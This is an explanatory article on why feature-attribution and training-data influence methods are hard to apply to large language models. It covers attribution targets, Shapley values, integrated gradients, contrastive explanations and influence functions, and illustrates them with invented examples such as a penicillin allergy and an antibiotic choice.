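# Why feature attribution and training-data influence methods are hard to apply to large language models

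## What the two kinds of explanation try to show

Feature attribution and training-data influence methods are two ways to explain a machine-learning model's output. A feature attribution method scores each part of an input, such as each word of a text, by how much it contributed to the output. A training-data influence method estimates how the output would change if a given example had been missing from the data the model learned from, or had been weighted differently. Researchers developed both mainly on models that return a single label, such as "spam" or "not spam", or a single number. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, return open-ended text, and both kinds of method are hard to apply to them.

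### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of three hundred tokens therefore takes three hundred predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and all the tokens generated before it. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

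The model computes the probabilities through a long calculation with its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) reports that the large models of that time had hundreds of billions of parameters, or even more than a trillion, and that the number of tokens in their training data was in the same range. During training, a program measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, which is called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each parameter. It shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Developers first train the model on a huge general collection (pretraining), then on smaller, specialised data (fine-tuning), which often includes human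 judgements about which of two answers is better.

A prediction depends on the input text and the model's parameters, which are learned from the training examples. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, used this observation to separate two questions. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The first question is which words in the prompt led to that reply, and the answer may simply be the name of the medicine. The second is which training documents led to it, and the answer may be a careless post on a web forum. Scores for the words in the prompt would not identify that post, even if they were perfectly accurate.

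*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a third question about which internal components of the network (neurons, layers) contributed to an output. Mechanistic interpretability, a separate field, studies that question. Attribution is also only one kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into a contribution from each feature, and treats rules, counterfactuals and examples as other kinds.

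### A film review and one score

Feature attribution is easiest to follow on a classifier that reads a film review and returns one number, the probability that the review is positive. For illustration, suppose the classifier gives the review "Thin plot but superb acting" a score of 0.88. We can then delete each word in turn, run the classifier again, and subtract the new score from 0.88.

| Word deleted | Score without it | Attribution |
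|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| plot | 0.87 | +0.01 |
| but | 0.79 | +0.09 |
| superb | 0.36 | +0.52 |
| acting | 0.84 | +0.04 |

"Superb" contributes most to the positive verdict, and "thin" counts slightly against it. Scoring five words takes six runs of the classifier, one on the full review and one for each deletion.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with real film reviews and three neural networks, measuring the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored near the top, as expected. The negative scores were more useful for finding out why a classifier fails, because they marked words whose removal improved the prediction. For one network, the most negative score went to "revelatory" in an unfavourable review that called a film flat "but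 with a revelatory performance". The network had evidently given too much weight to a word of praise that the rest of the sentence overrode.

The subtraction needs a single starting number, called the attribution target. A classifier provides one, but for a paragraph of free text somebody has to choose it. Even with a classifier, researchers have to choose which label to use. Li and colleagues scored words against the correct label, while Han and colleagues scored them against the label the model predicted. Using the correct label suits a search for errors, and using the predicted label is closer to asking why the model produced its output.

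### Other ways to compute the scores

Deleting one word at a time is the simplest kind of perturbation, which means removing or changing part of an input and observing how the output changes. This method can mislead even on a two-word review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier gives 0.70 to "not bad", 0.40 to "not" alone, 0.10 to "bad" alone and 0.50 to an empty review. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.60 and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.30, so both words appear to push the score up. These attributions sum to 0.90, although the whole review scores only 0.20 above an empty one.

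Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a word's effect over all subsets of the other words. In the example, adding "bad" to the empty review changes the score by −0.40 and adding it to "not" changes it by +0.30, so its Shapley value is −0.05. The same calculation gives +0.25 for "not". The two values now add up to exactly 0.20, and "bad" has changed sign. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into a general framework called SHAP. It showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature effects, only one solution has this adding-up property together with two other reasonable ones. The number of subsets doubles with every word, and a thirty-word review has more than a billion, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a sample of them.

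*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which repeatedly deletes random groups of words from a text and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's resulting scores, counting versions close to the original more heavily. The fitted weights are the explanation, and the simple model that supplies them is called a surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The influential words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The accuracy figure did not reveal this reliance on headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

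Gradient methods produce saliency scores without deleting any of the input. They apply the calculus used in training to the input, calculating how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. This takes little computation but describes only very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) therefore introduced integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one.

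All of these methods need something to stand in for an absent word, whether a gap, a neutral reference or an average over other possible values, and the scores depend on which stand-in the analyst picks. Because of this dependence, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that their scores become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

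To study the influence of training data, Koh and Liang (2017) asked in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* how a prediction would change if the model had been trained without one of its examples. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this, but it is far too slow. They instead estimated the effect with an influence function, a statistical formula that uses gradients and the curvature of the loss. The method ranks training examples from those that most supported the prediction to those that most opposed it.

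Han and colleagues compared such rankings with saliency scores on the same models. For film reviews, training examples that contained a review's most salient word tended to have more influence on its label. In a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, such examples tended to have less influence. The samples were small (50 reviews and 30 sentence pairs). In one pair, the model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training examples that most supported this judgment were mostly pairs that shared much of their wording, and one consisted of the same sentence twice. This suggests that the model may have relied on overlapping vocabulary without taking into account who encouraged whom, which saliency scores for individual words would hardly have revealed.

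### Faithful, plausible and worth relying on

An explanation of a model's output can be convincing but inaccurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

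Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that nobody can establish faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They consider it more sensible to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and use. This seems right, though it leaves open who decides what is enough.

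Most users want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe an answer. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. In both cases the aim is trust calibration, which means matching reliance on a system to how often it is right. Accepting its output when it is wrong is overreliance.

An explanation can also help users calibrate their trust in a model without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is not. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model worked. So a study in which explanations improve people's decisions is evidence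 that the explanations are useful, but it does not test whether they are faithful.

### What an investigator needs to see

The methods a person can run depend on their access to the model. A user with text-only access can send prompts and read replies but cannot see probabilities, weights or training data. They can still delete a word from a prompt and compare the two replies, but they have no score with which to calculate the difference. Log-probability access adds the probabilities that the model assigns to some output tokens, which can serve as the score for deletion, LIME and Shapley values. Full access includes the weights and gradients and, for influence methods, the training data and training record.

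*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access to an AI system: "black-box" access lets an auditor query the system, "white-box" access lets them see its weights, activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. If a company publishes its model's weights but not its training data, anyone with the hardware can use gradient attribution, but outsiders can't determine which training examples mattered.

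### The diagnosis of 2023

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers Liao and Vaughan argued that most existing explanation techniques "cannot be easily applied to LLMs". They wrote that some techniques are infeasible because the models are so large and complex. When companies don't release weights and training data, outsiders cannot use some saliency methods and cannot search for influential training examples. The complexity of language models' inputs and outputs also makes it difficult to build surrogate models of the kind LIME uses.

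Computation and secrecy are different kinds of obstacle. Better approximations or more hardware can make the computation more manageable. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training examples against a single test sentence, using a small model with most of its layers frozen. Scoring a trillion tokens would require far more computation, but it is not impossible in principle. Secrecy is a decision that a company could reverse or a law could override. Until then, researchers have to use workarounds. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, wanted attribution scores for ChatGPT's replies but had no access to its gradients, so they computed the scores on Vicuna-7B, a much smaller open model.

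Surrogates have a more basic problem, because a weighted sum of words can approximate a classifier's score near one review but cannot write a paragraph. Wu and colleagues agreed and noted that few explainable models exist for text generation. They were more hopeful about perturbation and gradient methods, which they considered relatively easy to extend from labels to generated replies, although the computation required grows with the length of the text. The 2023 diagnosis concerned the techniques of its time and came from a research agenda that did not test it experimentally. Each of its claims can be checked against evidence published since then.

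## What theory says about tracing an open-ended answer to its prompt

In the film-review example, the attribution target was the classifier's score. A chatbot's reply comes without such a number, so anyone tracing the reply to parts of the prompt has to choose one. They also have to choose which units to score (tokens, sentences or whole documents) and decide what it means for a unit to be absent. Different choices can rank different parts of the prompt as most influential.

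*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified the model score, the piece of output it refers to, what stays fixed during the calculation, the process that generates the text, and the features that may receive credit.

### Four attribution targets

Let x be the prompt and y the answer, a sequence of tokens y₁ to yₘ. At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits ℓ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

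p(a) = exp ℓ(a) / Σ exp ℓ(b), summing over every token b in the vocabulary.

The simplest target is the logit of one generated token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

ℓ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For a whole answer, the natural counterpart of a classifier's score is the log-probability of the answer, which is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the number of tokens in the answer. The division doesn't change how the prompt's parts rank for a given answer, because the answer's length is fixed.

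The sum of log-probabilities gives every token equal weight, so small changes across many tokens can outweigh a large change in the part of the answer that matters. Suppose a reply of 300 tokens recommends a drug, and the prompt includes the instruction "write formally". Deleting that instruction might lower the log-probability of 200 tokens by 0.05 each, a total of 10. Deleting the medical fact that decided the choice of drug might lower the log-probability of the drug's name by 2 and leave the other tokens unchanged. The instruction would then rank far above the medical fact.

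A contrast between two answers avoids some of this. It compares the actual answer y with an alternative y′:

log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x)

When both answers are single tokens, the denominators cancel and the contrast equals the difference between the two logits.

These three targets require probabilities. With text-only access, an analyst can run the model on an altered prompt z and measure how similar the new answer f(z) is to the original one:

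s(f(z), y)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call any function that turns an output into a number a scalarizer, and they tried several. One compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another uses a second language model to compute the probability of the original answer given the new one. A third uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The rankings from log-probability differed clearly from those based on similarity, and rankings also differed between similarity measures.

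Log-probability targets rescore the original answer by measuring how probable it would have been under a different prompt. Similarity targets instead have the model generate a new answer to that prompt and measure how much it differs from the original. Nguyen treats rescoring and regenerating as separate questions, which seems right, since an answer can lose half its probability and still be the one the model would give.

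Even seemingly equivalent scores for a single token can produce different rankings of the prompt tokens. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 120 factual questions, changing only whether the target was the generated token's logit, log-probability or probability. The rank correlation between the resulting rankings (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. The logit depends on the chosen token alone, while the log-probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. Probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, so their gradients rank the inputs identically at any single point. But integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes, and the two targets weight the points on that path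 differently.

### An antibiotic and two rankings

An invented example shows how much the target can matter. A doctor's prompt says that a patient is allergic to penicillin and has a chest infection, and asks for an antibiotic. The model favours azithromycin over amoxicillin, the only one of the two that is a penicillin. We delete each sentence in turn and record the probabilities of the two drugs.

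| Prompt | Azithromycin | Amoxicillin | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| Without the allergy | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Without the infection | 0.10 | 0.003 | 3.51 |

If the target is the log-probability of azithromycin, deleting the allergy sentence lowers it by 0.69 and deleting the infection sentence lowers it by 1.79, so the infection sentence ranks first. If the target is the log of the ratio of the two drugs' probabilities, deleting the allergy sentence lowers it by 4.09 and deleting the infection sentence raises it by about 0.11, so the allergy sentence ranks first.

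Both rankings are correct. The infection is the main reason the model names an antibiotic of this kind, and it raises the probability of both drugs by similar factors. The allergy is the reason the model names one rather than the other. A doctor who wants to check that the allergy influenced the answer could wrongly conclude from the first ranking that it had little effect.

Deleting the allergy sentence might leave azithromycin's logit unchanged but halve its probability by raising amoxicillin's logit. The allergy sentence would then score 0 on the logit, 0.69 on the log-probability and 4.09 on the contrast. A similarity measure based on shared wording would rate the change from "Prescribe azithromycin for the chest infection" to "Prescribe amoxicillin for the chest infection" as small because only one word differs, even though the change could harm the patient.

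The same problem affects comparisons between attribution methods, because researchers have to score the methods too. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that its method did better than simple string matching when the score came from a model judging whether one text followed from another, but worse when the score was log-likelihood.

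### Units and their absence

The antibiotic example used sentences as units. Scores for tokens would be harder to read, because a token may be only a fragment of a drug's name. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide a prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. They score the coarse units first and then break up only a few of them, which reduces both the number of model runs and the number of scores a person has to read.

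Repetition makes deletion-based scores misleading at any level of detail. If a patient's record mentions the allergy in two places, deleting either mention changes almost nothing, so both score near zero, although deleting them together would reverse the recommendation. Treating the two mentions as one unit solves this, but only if the analyst already knows that they belong together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related proof that separate scores for individual features cannot model some extremely simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can.

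We can also define the absence of a sentence in several ways. If we delete the allergy sentence, the record contains no information about allergies. If we replace it with "The patient has no known allergies", the record contains evidence against an allergy, and the model may recommend amoxicillin more firmly. We could also put a mask symbol in its place, or have another language model write a substitute. The right choice depends on what the analyst wants to know.

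*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives three formal definitions of a feature's absence. The analyst can replace the feature with a fixed reference value, average over values drawn without regard to the rest of the input, or average over values that are likely given the rest of the input. The two averages agree only when features are independent, and words in a sentence almost never are.

An average over likely words is the choice in Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. Their score for the prompt token in position i is

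Aᵢ = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x with position i unknown)

and the second probability is an average over every word w that could stand in that position:

p(y | x with position i unknown) = Σ p(y | x with w in position i) × p(w in position i | the rest of x)

Suppose a prompt says "allergic to penicillin" and, given the rest of the prompt, the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.7 in that position. The probability of the model recommending azithromycin is 0.60 with "penicillin" and would be 0.30 with any other allergy. Averaged over the possible allergies, that probability is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51, so the score for "penicillin" is log(0.60/0.51), or about 0.16. Comparing "penicillin" directly with "latex" would give log(0.60/0.30), or about 0.69. The averaged score is low because "penicillin" was easy to predict and so added little information, even though the recommendation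 depends on it.

The method spares the analyst from picking a replacement word, and Shilpika and colleagues present it as parameter-free and therefore less exposed to arbitrary choices by the user. But averaging is itself one way to define a word's absence, and an analyst who wants to know what would happen if the patient had a different allergy needs another definition.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

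The Shapley values in the "not bad" example follow from a general formula. Let v(S) be the value of the target when only the units in the set S are present, and let n be the number of units. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i, and |S| is the number of units in it. The weights w(S) amount to adding the units in a random order and averaging over all the orders.

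With two sentences, each weight is one half. Suppose the model gives azithromycin a probability of 0.02 when both sentences are missing. Adding the allergy raises the log-probability by 1.61 if the record is empty and by 0.69 if it already contains the infection, so the allergy's Shapley value is 1.15. Adding the infection raises the log-probability by 2.71 if the record is empty and by 1.79 if it already contains the allergy, so the infection's Shapley value is 2.25. The two values add up to 3.40, the difference in log-probability between the full record and the empty one.

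For a prompt of 20 sentences, the full calculation takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) runs, while deleting one sentence at a time takes 21. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a local version that combines each unit only with its neighbours, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. That version would miss two mentions of an allergy at opposite ends of a long record, because it never removes both at once. They also adapt LIME by limiting how many units it changes at once and how many altered prompts it uses. For example, ten altered prompts per sentence would mean 200 for this prompt.

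Integrated gradients avoids combinations altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the attribution of input number xᵢ for a model function F, relative to a baseline input x′, as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. In practice, a program adds up the gradient at 20 to 300 points, or as many as 1,000 for the translation system the paper examined. If F is smooth enough, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

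The baseline affects every score. If a model's output is three times its single input, then an input of 2 receives an attribution of 6 with a baseline of 0, and 3 with a baseline of 1. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which is a valid image. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends setting all the numbers that represent the words to zero, but notes that this does not correspond to any valid text. The points between the baseline and the prompt are not valid text either, so the method relies on the model's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training data.

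Some language models also lack the smoothness that completeness requires. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of the many sub-networks. As the input moves along the path, the router switches between sub-networks and the output jumps, which gradients do not capture. Nguyen measured how much of the change in OLMoE's output integrated gradients failed to account for. The median was 56% with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding points did not reliably help. When Nguyen kept the router's selection fixed along the path, the shortfall fell steadily, from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200, but fixing the selection is another choice that changes the scores.

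Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a simple function. For example, min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from 0 to their input values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Both methods meet the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output, so that requirement can't be used to choose between them.

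Attribution methods often disagree in practice too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey concludes that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That conclusion may give too little weight to cases in which a method is inaccurate for its own stated purpose, which only experiments can find.

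### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even when an attribution method works exactly as designed, a user may be unable to infer from its scores what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, this inference can be no better than guessing.

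The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the average output for the baseline. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature receives the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

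- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that interest the user.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any of the ways under test near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Now take two candidate descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". The user applies some rule that picks one of them on the basis of the attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity its worst-case probability of picking the second when that is true. Then, whatever the rule,

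specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

For example, suppose a loan model uses only income, and gives an approval score of 0.2 at an income of zero and 0.7 at the applicant's income. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution of income to be 0.5. The attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at the applicant's income or peaked a little lower and is now falling, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether a higher income would help. For models with more features, Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always alter a model far from the input to produce any attribution for a feature, without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

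SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements in the original paper's theorem, but satisfying them does not make the scores informative about nearby changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem does not apply to models known to be linear, because most methods then recover the model's behaviour exactly, or to plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also describes the worst case over all the models in a class, so a user who knows more about a particular model might do better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested how the methods perform on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but did not test language models. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of the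 tests. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

Most important, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running a model enough times will answer a precisely defined question, so the theorem does not rule out learning what a model does by running it. In their example, the model's output cannot change faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% changes the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time without any false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

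For language models, the result is mainly a reason not to use an attribution score to predict how the output would change if the prompt changed. Someone who sees a high integrated-gradients score for "penicillin" cannot infer from the score alone what the model would recommend if the patient were allergic to something else. To find out, they can change the word and run the model again. The theorem also assumes a feature that varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, so it has little bearing on a sentence that is either present or absent. Integrated gradients was not complete on Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem does not cover that case, but this is not evidence that the method is reliable there.

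### Answers that vary from run to run

Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model names azithromycin with probability 0.60, two runs of the identical prompt will differ in whether they name that drug 48% of the time. If the recommendation changes after we delete a sentence from the prompt, comparing one reply from each version therefore cannot show that the deletion caused the change.

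Log-probability targets avoid this difficulty because the probability of a given answer to a given prompt does not depend on which tokens the software picks. Always taking the most probable token also removes most of the randomness, but it hides gradual shifts. If a token's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, the reply may stay the same. To detect such shifts, a user with text-only access has to compare many replies to the original prompt with many replies to the altered one.

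The full comparison is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 300 tokens. Many of these also mean the same thing. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The paper's method therefore samples replies to the original prompt and to a version in which one token is replaced by one of its nearest neighbours in meaning, then computes the similarity between pairs of replies. The token matters if replies to the original prompt resemble one another more than they resemble replies to the altered prompt. A statistical test indicates whether the difference could be due to chance.

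The method requires only the model's text output and a way to compute embeddings. But it measures the effect of a small substitution, so its results don't show what would happen if the token were deleted. It also takes a lot of computation. Testing three substitutes for each token in a 200-token prompt, with 20 replies to each altered prompt, requires 12,000 replies.

### When output becomes input

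A model's next word depends on the words it has already generated as well as on the prompt, so an attribution can divide credit between them. Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" over the whole context may give most of the credit to "Le chien est", which does help predict the next word. Finding where the meaning of "noir" came from requires keeping the French words fixed and giving credit only to the English ones, which points to "black".

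In Nguyen's experiment with factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution on average, the question 25% and the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) 10%. Formatting tokens received the rest. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so these shares may not hold for longer answers. Keeping the generated tokens fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and nearly half of the top five were different.

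Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the prompt did not matter because the model's earlier output received a high score. Suppose a model inserts a false claim into a summary of a document, and the attribution method assigns most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. A misleading sentence in the document may still have led to the error by shaping those words.

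Keeping the generated text fixed also misses this indirect influence. Walker and Ewetz argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) that most existing methods add up only the prompt's direct effects on each generated token and discard the effects that pass through earlier output. This omission matters most when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

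Their remedy is a table A that records how much each piece of text contributed directly to each later piece. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the contributions to each generated piece add up to 1. They then add up the influence along every route from the prompt to the answer:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, A holds the direct influences, A² holds the influences that pass through one intermediate piece, and so on. The series ends because text can influence only what comes after it.

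Suppose the model in the antibiotic example first writes "Avoid penicillins" and then recommends azithromycin. Suppose also that the allergy accounts for 0.9 of the intermediate sentence and the infection for 0.1, and that the recommendation depends directly on the allergy, the infection and the intermediate sentence with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Direct effects alone would rank the infection above the allergy. If we split the intermediate sentence's 0.6 between the two according to their shares in it, the allergy gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 in total and the infection gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

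The calculation rests on strong simplifications, which Walker and Ewetz acknowledge. They describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and do not claim that it depicts the model's internal computation. The calculation combines influence linearly, although the model is far from linear. It also sets negative scores to zero, which removes evidence against an answer, and in medicine that evidence may decide the case. Walker and Ewetz say they do this because negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph. The method also assumes that the written reasoning helped to produce the answer, which is not always true.

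In a conversation, earlier messages also influence later replies through the user. For example, a patient's second message may respond to a mistaken suggestion in the model's first reply. We can trace the model's second reply to the words of that message, but we can't calculate from the model what the patient would have written if the first reply had been different. If we change the patient's first message and generate a new reply, the second message may no longer make sense. We can either keep the rest of the conversation fixed, which leaves out the first message's indirect influence, or have someone write a new second message.

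### Why this drug and not that one?

Stating the question precisely removes much of the ambiguity. The two rankings in the antibiotic example conflict only while "why azithromycin?" could mean either "why an antibiotic of this kind?" or "why this drug and not amoxicillin?" The second question makes the target a contrast with a named alternative. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that defining the task precisely matters more than choosing a sophisticated method, because direct tests can often answer a precise question.

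Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, worked this idea out for single tokens. If q is the model's output score for a token, the contrastive score of prompt token i is

(q(y | x) − q(y | x without i)) − (q(y′ | x) − q(y′ | x without i))

which is the calculation behind the 4.09 for the allergy, with log-probability as q. They point out that every choice of a token mixes decisions about grammar with decisions about meaning. When GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", an ordinary attribution typically gives most of the credit to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That is true of "crying" and "walking" as well. In the contrast with "crying", the credit goes to "dog", and in the contrast with "walking" it goes to "stop".

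Yin and Neubig also tested their contrastive scores on sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct grammar, such as a plural noun that requires "themselves" instead of "herself". These scores generally identified that word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random ones.

A contrastive explanation depends on which alternative is used, though. The antibiotic doxycycline, like azithromycin, is not a penicillin, so an explanation of why the model named azithromycin rather than doxycycline might give the allergy a score near zero. Someone who does not know which other drugs the model was likely to name may pick an uninformative alternative. Access to log-probabilities helps if it covers the most likely alternatives at the point where the drug's name appears.

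Longer answers make the alternative harder to specify. If a reply recommends azithromycin "once a day for three days" and we change only the drug's name to amoxicillin, the altered reply will be improbable partly because the dosage no longer fits. We could write a complete alternative reply, but it would differ from the original in many ways at once. We could also limit the question to the position where the drug's name appears, which would leave the rest of the reply unexplained. Some questions, such as which parts of a patient's record shaped a summary of it, have no natural alternative. Even with a precise contrast, the analyst must choose what unit of the prompt to examine and decide whether removing an allergy means leaving allergies out of the record or stating that the patient has none.

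## What theory says about tracing an answer to training data

A penicillin allergy in a patient's record can explain why a model recommended azithromycin rather than amoxicillin, but not how the model learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Influence functions are meant to trace that knowledge to training documents without retraining the model.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z of a model with parameters θ. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

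J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Koh and Liang adapted the derivation from robust statistics. Instead of removing z outright, we give it a small extra weight ε, so that training would minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). This moves the minimum from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, Δ is small too, and we can replace the first term by the straight-line approximation ∇J(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. It has one row and one column per parameter. ∇J(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. In the second term we can use θ̂ instead of θ̂ + Δ, because the difference is a small number times another small number. That leaves

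Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Now let f be the attribution target, such as the log-probability of an answer. It changes by roughly its own gradient times Δ:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The estimate is therefore the training gradient times the inverse Hessian times the query gradient, divided by n. Someone still has to choose the target, and the training documents may rank differently if the target is the log-probability of azithromycin than if it is the difference between the log-probabilities of azithromycin and amoxicillin.

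The formula is easy to check on a model with a single parameter θ that always predicts θ. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 4. There, the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the second derivative of the loss is 1. The formula predicts that removing 10 changes θ by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is −2.

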